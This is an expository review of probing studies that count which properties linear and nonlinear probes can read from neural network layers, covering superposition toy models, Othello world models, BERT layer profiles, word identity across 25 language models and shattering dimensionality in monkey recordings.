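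The total of 60 is a count of stored features, not of successful probes, and it does not carry over to real networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that computing the total requires knowing which direction belongs to which feature, and that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the result. Shi and colleagues instead count the features that a decoder can recover per dimension, after fixing the type of decoder, the distribution of the features and the permitted error.

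Later work also showed that interference is not always noise. The main toy experiments used independent features, but words in real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, each recording whether a common word occurred in a passage of Wikipedia text. The word "December" raised the output for "Christmas", which was usually correct. When the layer was narrow, or when training penalised large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters and the months of the year formed a circle.

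If correlated features vary in only m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them from m dimensions, however many features there are. The toy models' count would then be far too low. In the ideal linear solution that Prieto and colleagues describe, the squared lengths add up to exactly m, so the count would equal the width of the layer even if a linear probe could read all 10,000 words.

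### Familiar and new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on inputs that combine features which appeared only separately in the training data. Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. The probe is trained to detect whether z₁, the value of feature 1, exceeds 0.5. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

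The failure is easy to calculate when the directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 120° apart. Let a₁ have length 2 and the others length 1, so that a₃ = −a₂ − a₁/2. Any activation vector is some multiple of a₁ plus some multiple of a₂, and a linear probe can read the multiple of a₁:

| Active features | What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (familiar) | z₁ | 100% |
| 2 and 3 (familiar) | −z₃/2, never above 0.5 | 100% |
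| 1 and 3 (new) | z₁ − z₃/2 | 75% |

On the new combination, the probe misses half of the cases in which z₁ exceeds 0.5 and produces no false positives. With other angles between the directions, its accuracy can range from nearly 50% to nearly 100%. Testing on held-out data with the familiar combinations would not reveal these errors, because the probe classifies all of that data correctly.

The layer still has the information. Each pair of features fills its own third of the plane, so the vector's position determines which two are active and what their values are. But the correct boundary runs parallel to a₂ for one combination and parallel to a₃ for the other, so even a linear probe trained on all the combinations would make some errors.

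The larger simulations used between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, usually with 10 active at once. The label was again whether the first feature's value exceeded 0.5. In the training data, the first feature was active only alongside other features from the first half of the list. Features from the second half also appeared, but only when the first feature was inactive. In the test data for new combinations, the first feature was active only alongside features from the second half.

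Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with two methods that look for features without using labels. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, along with an encoder that picks a few of them for each activation vector in a single pass. *Per-input sparse coding* also uses a dictionary D, but solves a fresh problem for every activation vector h. It looks for the list of feature values c that minimises

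½|h − Dc|² + λ · (the sum of the absolute values of c),

where λ controls how strongly the method favours lists with few active features. A simple classifier then predicted the label from the recovered features.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary got about 97% of the new combinations right at every size tested. When it had to learn the dictionary, its score depended on the number of features. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training inputs, sparse coding scored 88% on new combinations and the linear probe scored 68%. Every sparse autoencoder scored lower than the probe. In a separate comparison with up to 500 features, sparse coding scored 92% and the probe 83%. With thousands of features, sparse coding could no longer learn a good dictionary and scored lower than the probe.

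The autoencoders' main problem was also the dictionary. Keeping their dictionary but replacing their one-pass encoder with per-input optimisation barely improved the recovered features. The average correlation between recovered and true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most designs, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when sparse coding learned its own dictionary. More training data didn't help the autoencoders. In a simulation with 5,000 features, of which 10 were active, a standard autoencoder switched on about 120, and only about one of those was among the 10.

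Testing only one probe can miss widespread failure among the others. With 10,000 features, the linear probes' outputs had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the features they were meant to read. Yet the output for the first feature ranked new combinations well, with an AUROC of about 0.93. Superposition may not be the only reason for the low average, because the training set had just 5,000 inputs and a typical feature was active in only about five of them.

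It is unclear how much this matters for counts in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same methods on eight text-classification tasks and found small differences. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tests used familiar combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations.

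Image datasets make such a test easier, since researchers can generate a picture for every combination of shape, size, colour and position. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained one linear probe per concept on 10% of the combinations and tested it on unseen ones. The probes did better on networks whose activation vectors were closer to a sum of one vector per concept. A decodability count could use the same design, counting a property only if its probe works on combinations withheld from training.

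### A student network 128 units wide

Researchers can also vary the width of a layer and see which properties stop being readable. Sarkar and Deka (2026) did this in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* using distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher was Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024. The students also had 24 layers, but their widths ranged from 128 to 1,024.

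For each of six yes-or-no concepts, Sarkar and Deka collected 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative passages, averaged the layer-12 activation vectors over each passage, and trained a linear probe on 80% of them. The table gives accuracy on the rest:

| Concept | Student, 128 wide | Student, 768 wide | Student, 1,024 wide | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 75.0% | 75.9% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| French | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
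| Contains code | 86.9% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Sports | 94.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| Legal text | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Medical text | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.6% |

The mean absolute change in accuracy between the teacher and the narrowest student was 1.27 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka interpret the rise for code and the fall for sports as a sign that the student reallocated its capacity, but with 800 test passages per concept, changes of this size could be largely noise. At a 90% threshold, the decodability count is four in each of the four networks.

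The narrow student was nevertheless a much worse imitation of the teacher. Its distillation loss levelled off at 1.32 nats per token, compared with 0.59 for the student as wide as the teacher. Sarkar and Deka attribute the difference to thousands of minor features that the student had no room for. A sparse autoencoder found 28,665 features in the teacher's layer 12, each inactive about 99.2% of the time. If α is that inactive share, their formula for the number of features per dimension is

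g(α) = 1 / [(1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α))],

which gives about 27. A layer of width 128 would then hold 3,446 features and lose the other 25,219, or 88% of them.

No one has checked the 88% estimate with probes. The autoencoder had 32,768 slots, so a larger one might have found more features, and the simulations described above give reason to doubt that an autoencoder's features match the network's own. The formula comes from compressed sensing, so it concerns nonlinear recovery rather than linear probes. The students learned their own weights from scratch, so they may not have kept a subset of the teacher's features.

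Six easy properties could not show whether the layer was full. They need at most six directions, which leaves at least 122 of the 128 dimensions for everything else. Training also strongly favors keeping them, since knowing that a passage is in French helps to predict nearly every word of it. A crowded layer probably first drops rare features that matter little for prediction, just as the toy models left out the least important features. A test for fullness would need many more properties than the layer has dimensions, including rare properties and ones that vary independently. If every property on a list passes, the count is only a lower bound.

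### Sixty-four squares of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs trapped in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers of width 512 on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the sequence of moves, and after training it predicted a legal next move 99.99% of the time. The moves determine the whole board, so researchers know the values of 64 variables, one for each square, at every point in a game and can look for all of them in one activation vector.

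Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes were right 77% to 80% of the time, not much better than the 71% to 73% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached 98%. These results suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probes and changed the labels. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose to as much as 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the comparison on a network they had trained themselves. Their results are in the two middle columns, with Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes on the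 right:

| Layer | Linear probe, colour | Linear probe, mine or yours | Nonlinear probe, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

(In Nanda and colleagues' table, the layer numbers for the relative labels appear to start from zero. The 99% that Lee and colleagues' survey places at the fourth layer therefore seems to match the fifth row here.)

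These averages limit the decodability count. With the relative labels, the average error at layer 6 is 0.5%, which adds up to 32 percentage points over the 64 squares. Each square below a 90% threshold accounts for more than 10 of those points, so at most three squares can fail and the count is at least 61. With the colour labels, average accuracy is 75%, so at most 53 squares can pass, and the real number could be far lower. Accuracy also changes differently with depth for the two sets of labels, climbing steadily for one and staying flat for the other.

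The relative labels suit the network because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player moving. Some attention heads attend only to that player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Working out a disc's colour requires multiplying its ownership by whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. If a researcher recorded only positions with black to move, however, "black" and "mine" would be the same label, and linear probes would read colour as accurately as ownership.

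Even the 75% for colour is less than it seems. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the board without using the network's activations at all, from a record of who placed each disc and when, ignoring every flip. This baseline reached 80%, while a linear colour probe on the network reached 74%. For the relative labels the baseline was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. Garg expresses such results as the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

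(probe score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

The best possible score is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe achieves 92% of the possible improvement for the relative labels. For colour, the linear probe's share is negative and the nonlinear probe's is 45%. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, so more data might raise these shares.

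Othello also allows a direct test of joint decoding, because all 64 probes read the same vector. If each probe were 99.5% accurate and errors were independent, the probes would get the whole board right in about 73% of positions. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes got every square right with the first layer at which the network's own predictions of legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. In some positions, the probes did not get the whole board right at any layer. The network may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

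Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can also read whether the latest move flipped the disc on each square, with an F1 score of 0.97. But this longer list of properties still doesn't test how much the layer can hold. Each square needs at most two directions for its state and one for the flip, so all the squares together need at most 192 of the 512 dimensions, and the network could store them without superposition.

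## Surveys of named properties across the layers of trained networks

For about a decade, researchers have compiled lists of properties for trained vision and language networks without knowing how much the lists leave out. The lists have grown from a handful of properties to more than 200, and researchers still disagree about what the resulting depth profiles mean.

### Early surveys

In 2016, Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins and colleagues applied linear decoders to recordings from two areas along the visual pathway of monkeys, which were shown objects at varying positions, sizes and angles. The decoders read position, size and pose better from the later area (inferior temporal cortex) than from the earlier one (V4), contrary to a common view that the pathway gradually discards such details to arrive at the object's category. These properties also became easier to read in the later layers of an artificial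 network trained only to name objects. A property can therefore become more readable with depth even if the network isn't trained to report it.

A year later, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues counted visual concepts layer by layer in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels of more than a thousand concepts, from colours to whole scenes. They compared the region where each unit in a layer was most active with the region each concept occupied, and counted the unit as a detector for the best-matching concept if the overlap was large enough. Early layers had detectors mainly for colours and textures, while deeper layers had more detectors for objects and their parts.

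This count is stricter than a decodability count, because a single unit has to match the concept. Rotating a layer's axes changes every unit but leaves linear probes as accurate as before, since a probe's weights can rotate too. When Bau and colleagues tried such a rotation, the number of concepts with a detector fell sharply.

For language, the standard list became the ten sentence properties that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018. Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues probed for all ten at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base in 2019. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, give the best layer for each:

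| Type | Property | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word from a fixed list occurs | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the grammatical tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Top-level phrase structure | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have traded places | 9 |
| Semantic | Subject singular or plural | 6 |
| Semantic | Object singular or plural | 7 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
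| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have traded places | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether a noun or verb is a random replacement | 12 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reached a similar conclusion the same year in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), using eight other tasks and the 24-layer version of the model. They reported that parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The title refers to older language software, which often ran these steps in roughly that order.

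### One number for a whole profile

To order properties by depth, researchers have to reduce each accuracy curve to a single depth. The simplest choice is the first layer at which accuracy passes a threshold. This suits a decodability count, which already uses a threshold. But if the curve rises slowly, a small change in the threshold can shift the depth by many layers.

Another choice is the layer with the highest accuracy. When accuracy varies little across layers, noise largely determines which layer that is. In Jawahar and colleagues' results for tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 test sentences, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so that difference is too small to show whether accuracy for tense peaks in the middle of BERT or near the top.

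Tenney and colleagues averaged over layers instead. They trained a series of probes, each of which read a weighted mix of all layers up to layer ℓ. The gain from layer ℓ is then

Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1,

and the *expected layer* is the average layer number, weighted by gain:

E = the sum of ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / the sum of Δ(ℓ).

Each probe also takes the earlier layers as input, so the measure counts only what a layer adds to them. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines this measure with probes for sentence structure to study the order in which a network builds a grammatical tree.

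Very different curves can have the same expected layer. Take two properties in a 12-layer network, both of which start at 50% accuracy and end at 90%:

| Property | Layer 0 | Layers 1–5 | Layers 6–10 | Layers 11–12 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 6 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 6 |

Property A gains all 40 points at layer 6. Property B gains 20 points at layer 1 and 20 at layer 11, so its E is also (1 × 20 + 11 × 20)/40 = 6, although it gains nothing at layer 6. B becomes readable five layers before A with a threshold of 65%, but five layers after A with a threshold of 85%.

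In fact, the expected layer depends only on the average height of the curve. Let r(ℓ) be the share of the total gain reached by layer ℓ, and let L be the number of layers. Rearranging the sum gives

E = L − [r(0) + r(1) + … + r(L − 1)].

Any two curves with the same average r therefore have the same expected layer, however the gains fall within the network.

The average also stops being meaningful when accuracy falls. If a score rises from 60% to 90% at layer 1 and drops to 70% at layer 10, the formula gives an average layer of (30 − 200)/10 = −17. Such drops are common and sometimes large in Tenney and colleagues' results, as Niu and colleagues point out, even though a probe with access to every earlier layer should in principle never get worse. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the extra layer can cause the probe to overfit. If so, each Δ(ℓ) reflects both what the layer adds and how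 much the extra inputs make the probe overfit.

Tenney and colleagues also reported a *centre of gravity*, the average of the layer numbers weighted by the weight the final probe gives each layer. It does not require subtracting scores, but the weights depend on the length of each layer's vectors. A layer whose vectors are twice as long as another's needs only half the weight to have the same influence, so a layer with long vectors can look less important than it is.

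### Does BERT handle grammar before meaning?

The table of best layers only partly supports the claim about BERT. Surface properties peak first, but the syntactic properties and four of the five semantic ones all peak at layers 6 to 9. Niu and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none, to measure how well the best layers match the expected order. τ was 0.60 for all ten properties and 0.27 without the two surface properties.

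The second figure depends heavily on how one labels the properties. Niu and colleagues concede that tense and grammatical number are arguably part of grammar rather than meaning. Labeling them syntactic would raise τ from 0.27 to 0.60, but it would leave only two semantic properties, too few to establish an order.

Tenney and colleagues' two summary measures also give different results. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected order, while the centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.32.

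Niu and colleagues explain the high figure by the gains for semantic tasks being spread across more layers, rather than coming from a separate late stage. Suppose, for example, that a grammatical task gets all its gain from layer 1 of a 24-layer network, while a semantic task gets 60% of its gain from layer 1 and the rest evenly from layers 2 to 24. The expected layers are 1 and 5.8, even though layer 1 contributes most to both tasks. In the real data, all eight tasks had their largest gain in the first four layers, and six had it in the first. Niu and colleagues also ranked the layers by gain for each task. Earlier layers tended to bring larger gains in all eight, most strongly for parts of speech (τ = 0.66) and least for classifying the relation between two entities (0.26).

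They also object that layer numbers give only an order, so averaging them is a statistical fallacy. This objection seems less serious, because layers are equal steps in the network's computation, and an average layer number is meaningful as long as nobody mistakes it for the place where something happens.

Niu and colleagues then tried a different probe, GridLoc, which learns to assign attention weights to layers and tokens separately for each sentence. They trained it on Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks with 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training each. The layer with the most attention again separated surface properties from the others (τ = 0.50 for all ten tasks) but hardly separated syntax from meaning (τ = 0.13). That layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task, and two seeds could produce quite different patterns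 for the same task.

Results from other models and methods are mixed. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, though the order looked less regular when parts of speech were examined more closely. The most useful layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured each layer's gain over the previous one for two pairs of syntactic tasks, with one easier and one harder task per pair. The expected order held for only one pair.

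*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 56 probing studies that reported which layers made syntax most readable, most commonly the middle ones. The studies typically described syntax as weaker in other layers rather than absent. A peak for syntax in the middle layers is therefore fairly well supported, but it doesn't establish that meaning comes in later layers.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) connects the same debate to a geometric measure of how token vectors repel others. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, this measure separates function words such as "the" from content words, with a correlation of up to 0.8. The separation fades in later layers. This is weak evidence for early syntactic processing, because whether a token is a function word depends mostly on the token itself, so a network could represent this from the start without analysing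 the sentence.

### Which token to read

For most of the ten tasks, GridLoc's choice of token was far more stable than its choice of layer. It usually attended to the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. It attended to the verb, or the piece of the verb that carries the ending (such as "ed"), for tense, to the subject noun for the number of the subject, and to the special token that BERT adds at the start of every input for sentence length. The attention shows where the useful vectors were, but GridLoc includes a small recurrent network that reads the whole sentence to decide where to attend, so the probe itself is partly responsible for finding the subject noun.

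A property's depth profile can change completely with the token being probed. In "She drove her car", the word "drove" indicates past tense, so a probe on that token can succeed at layer 0. The final token, "car", carries no information about tense until an attention step brings it over. The same property in the same network could therefore become readable in an early layer at the verb and in a middle layer at the end of the sentence.

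The exception was the depth of the grammatical tree, for which GridLoc attended to different tokens at different layers. Prepositions got the most attention at layer 3.2 on average, and nouns at layer 7.3. Both are parts of speech, so they would belong to the same step of the supposed pipeline. Averaging over tokens would hide this difference.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani asked whether findings from BERT hold for more recent models. They probed every layer for two properties of a word: its lexeme (the dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). The probes read the residual stream at the word's last token. The models ranged from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the texts covered six languages.

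Linear probes gave these results for four of the models in English:

| Model | Property | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Inflection | 93.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| BERT-base | Lexeme | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | Inflection | 93.9% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | Lexeme | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
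| Gemma 2 2B | Inflection | 93.6% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lexeme | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91.2% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lexeme | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

Inflection stays readable at every layer, while lexeme accuracy generally falls with depth. The fall was steepest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani acknowledge that some of the contrast may come from the tasks rather than the models, because identifying lexemes is much harder. There are thousands of them, and many are rare.

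The decline in lexeme accuracy also shows how a gain-weighted average can mislead. BERT-base's five lexeme scores never rise, so the numerator and denominator of the expected-layer formula are both negative. The formula gives about layer 7, which is the average position of the losses but could be mistaken for a sign that the property emerges in the middle layers.

A count with a 90% threshold would include inflection at all five depths in each of these models, even though the error rate in BERT-base falls by about two-thirds, from 6.6% to 2.3%, by the middle layer. Much of this improvement probably comes from context, because many English forms are ambiguous without it. "Walked", for example, can be a past tense or a participle. Using one threshold for every property can therefore miss large improvements in properties that were already easy to read.

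Correcting for memorisation with a control task changes the shape of the curve again. In Gemma 2 2B, inflection accuracy dips slightly in the middle of the network, but selectivity peaks there, at 56.5 points, because accuracy on the random labels drops to 40%, from 51% at both neighbouring depths. Word identity is hardest to read at this depth, and the peak reflects that more than it reflects how well the probe reads inflection.

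Li and Subramani show that word identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers, but their evidence that it becomes increasingly nonlinear is thin. For lexemes, their nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher than the linear ones at most depths, so most of the decline affected both. The nonlinear probes had just 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of lexemes, and a larger probe might have recovered much more. The results therefore don't establish how much of word identity remains in nonlinear form.

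In two models with public training checkpoints, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, probes identified lexemes more accurately early in training than at the end. Probes could already read inflection at the earliest checkpoints, and their accuracy improved only a little after that. So a trained network can have fewer readable properties than a half-trained one because it has learned representations that are better for prediction.

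### Properties that a layer merely passes on

A flat profile tempts readers to think that every layer computes the property. But in most current transformers, each layer adds an update u to the vector it receives:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + u(ℓ).

If a probe with weights w reads a property at layer ℓ − 1, its score at the next layer is w·h(ℓ − 1) + w·u(ℓ). As long as the update adds little along w, the same probe keeps working. A property in the word embeddings can therefore pass a threshold at all 32 layers of a model, although no layer did anything to it. (BERT rescales the sum after each step, so there the equation holds only approximately.)

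Probing a component's output, instead of the running total in the residual stream, helps to distinguish the two cases. Li and Subramani compared probes on the residual stream with probes on the outputs of attention heads. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was about 60% to 90% on the residual stream but only 20% to 40% on the attention outputs. Much of the word identity readable in those layers therefore probably came from earlier ones, although the feed-forward steps could also have contributed. Inflection accuracy on the attention outputs was 70% to 100%, so its flat profile may involve some active copying as well as passive carry-over.

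A check that takes less work is to apply the probe from one layer, unchanged, to a later one. If it still works, the network probably still represents the property in the same direction. If it fails but a probe newly trained on the later layer succeeds, later layers have moved the property to a different direction or written a new version of it, or the average activation has shifted so much that the old threshold no longer works.

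For the count as a whole, researchers can report *arrivals* and *losses*. An arrival at layer ℓ is a property that passes there but not at layer ℓ − 1, and a loss is the reverse. Then

N(ℓ) = N(ℓ − 1) + arrivals − losses.

Two 12-layer networks could have the same depth profile, with a count of 50 at every layer, but differ in how much the set of passing properties changes between layers. In one, the same 50 properties might pass throughout. In the other, each layer after the first might lose five properties and gain five that passed at no earlier layer, so that 105 different properties pass at some point.

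Arrivals and losses are more sensitive to noise than the count is, because a property close to the threshold can cross it repeatedly. In the table, lexeme identity in Llama 3.1 8B passes an 80% threshold at the start, fails it at 25% and 50% of the depth, passes at 75% and fails at the end, although the three middle scores lie within 2.2 points of each other. Using two thresholds would prevent most of these false events. For example, a property could count as having arrived when it reaches 82% and as lost only when it then drops below 78%. A loss means only that linear probes no longer read the property well, since the information may survive in another form.

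### More than 200 datasets, one layer

Most surveys have covered few properties or few models. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviewed 274 probing studies published from 2015 to August 2023, covering 289 tasks and 161 language models. Researchers had tested only three of the models on more than 20% of the tasks, and only one task, part-of-speech tagging, on more than 20% of the models. They had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, and much of what the field believed about layers therefore came from that one model.

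Waldis and colleagues built a benchmark of 208 English datasets in five groups: morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. They trained linear probes for each dataset on 59 models, and no model was best throughout. The models did better on morphology and syntax than on the other groups, and scores generally rose with model size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved scores on morphology and syntax but had mixed effects on the other groups.

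This is the longest of the lists, but the probes read only the last layer, so the results don't show how the properties vary with depth. Using only the last layer may also affect comparisons between models. Waldis and colleagues found that decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama, which read from left to right, lagged behind encoders such as BERT, which see the whole sentence. They report that even decoders with 70 billion parameters represented words less stably than encoders with 110 million.

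Part of this gap may come from the choice of layer. A decoder's last layer is used to predict the next word, so it may keep less information about the current one. In Li and Subramani's inflection scores, for example, BERT-base leads GPT-2 Small by 4.2 points at the last layer but by only 0.6 in the middle of the two networks. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a larger decoder, beats BERT-base even at the last layer. Repeating the benchmark at each model's best layer, chosen on separate data, would show how much of the gap comes from where the models store the information.

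### Overlapping concepts in arithmetic

In November 2026, by contrast, Kumar and colleagues tested many concepts in one narrow domain, two-digit arithmetic. Most of the concepts passed, but most pairs of them had directions closer together than expected by chance.

They built each probe from averages. For the units digit of the answer, for example, they averaged the activation vectors of all problems ending in 0, all those ending in 1, and so on. They then kept the directions along which the ten averages differed more than they did when the labels were shuffled. Those directions span the concept's *probe subspace*. Ten averages can differ along at most nine directions. Nine was also the median number of dimensions across all concepts, with a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199.

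A raw count of properties ignores the size of the subspace each one occupies. The units digit counts as one property if the list contains it as a single ten-valued label, but as up to ten if the list has separate entries for whether the digit is 0, whether it is 1, and so on, even though the subspace is the same.

Overlap inflates the count in a less obvious way. Suppose a layer stored only the product of the two units digits (the partial product), which determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry. The average vector for answers ending in 1 would be a weighted mean of the averages for the partial products 1, 21 and 81, and answers ending in 2 would have a different mean. The last digit would therefore normally pass the test, and so would the carry, so one stored quantity would be counted as three properties. The subspaces for the last digit and the carry would lie entirely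 inside the subspace for the partial product.

The overlap is more likely to come from shared arithmetic than from a lack of room. About 96 concepts passed per layer, averaging 18.3 dimensions each, so they could all have fit at right angles to one another in about 1,760 of the 4,096 available dimensions.

"Overlap" also covers a wide range of cases. Kumar and colleagues counted two subspaces as overlapping if the smallest angle between them was more than 10 degrees below the low end of the range for random subspaces of the same size. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces in a layer this wide, the smallest angle is about 85 degrees. A pair can therefore qualify at around 74 degrees, where even the closest directions share less than 8% of their variance, while another pair might coincide completely. So the finding that 78% to 91% of pairs overlap does not mean that the true number of concepts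 is only a tenth or a fifth of the count.

Alongside the count, a survey could report the number of dimensions that all the probe subspaces span together. If 96 concepts spanned 1,700 dimensions, they would be nearly separate, while a span of 200 would mean that most of them reused the same directions. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) compared probe subspaces for nine tasks in syntax, semantics and reasoning.

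Two properties that share directions may not share them equally. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, worked with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and a probe with one hidden layer that recognised parts of speech. They subtracted the average vector of auxiliary verbs, such as "has" in "has done", from the vectors of ordinary verbs, and the probe's accuracy on ordinary verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the average vector of ordinary verbs from the vectors of auxiliaries lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors made little difference. A single overlap score for the pair would not show this asymmetry, so deciding whether two properties are separate takes experiments that remove each one in turn and measure the other.

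## Counts over arbitrary groupings of the inputs

Surveys of named properties depend on which properties someone thought to list. An alternative is to fix a small set of conditions, such as eight kinds of sentence, and test every way of dividing them into two groups. Each such division, called a dichotomy, counts as a property whether or not it has a name.

Suppose the eight conditions are the combinations of past or present tense, plural or singular subject, and question or statement. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight conditions, but this counts each split into two groups of four twice, so there are 35 balanced dichotomies. Three of them are the original variables. Three more are the exclusive-or (XOR) of two variables, which is true when exactly one of them is true, for example when a sentence is past or plural but not both. Another is the parity of all three variables, which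 is true when an odd number of them are true. Most of the other 28 have no simple description.

The number of balanced dichotomies grows quickly, from 6,435 for 16 conditions to about 1.35 million for 24, so researchers with many conditions usually test a random sample of dichotomies.

### Three scores for one layer

Researchers usually call the result *shattering dimensionality*, but they use the name for two scores. Some mean the average accuracy of linear classifiers over all balanced dichotomies, and others mean the share of dichotomies on which a linear classifier's accuracy passes a threshold. An older score counts every dichotomy that passes, including unbalanced ones, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the count.

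These scores can differ widely. Suppose the activation vectors for the eight conditions are the corners of a cube, with one axis per variable and no noise. A plane can separate only 7 of the 35 balanced dichotomies. Three of these split the conditions by a single variable, and four split them by a majority vote, such as "at least two of past, plural and question". For each of the other 28, the best plane still puts six or seven of the eight conditions on the correct side.

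| Score | Cube | Eight points in general position, at least 7 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy of the best classifiers | 89% | 100% |
| Share of dichotomies above 90% accuracy | 20% | 100% |
| Share of dichotomies above 80% accuracy | 89% | 100% |
| Logarithm of the number of separable divisions | 6.7 | 8 |

The cube looks nearly perfect by mean accuracy but poor by the share of dichotomies above 90%. Lowering the threshold to 80% raises that share from 20% to 89%, because 24 of the dichotomies have a best accuracy of 87.5%. The cube has only three dimensions, although the logarithm is easy to mistake for a number of dimensions.

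By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier can split a few points in a wide layer into any two groups if the points are in general position. A low score must therefore come from noise or from a regular arrangement of the points, such as the cube.

### Recordings from monkeys and mice

Neuroscientists developed these scores to study the brain. A 2013 study applied the logarithmic score to the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions. Two monkeys saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. There were four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of memory test, which gives 24 conditions and 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways to label them.

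The researchers estimated that a linear classifier could produce all 17 million labellings if it read from enough neurons. They had recorded only 237 neurons, so they made more by copying recorded responses and swapping the identities of the objects. For comparison, they simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable. With those neurons, the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the classifier could produce was below 8, out of a maximum of 24.

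On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the score fell, but classifiers could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. Counting only the two objects would not have revealed this difference. The researchers traced the difference to the part of each neuron's response that is not a sum of separate responses to the variables. That part makes XORs linearly readable.

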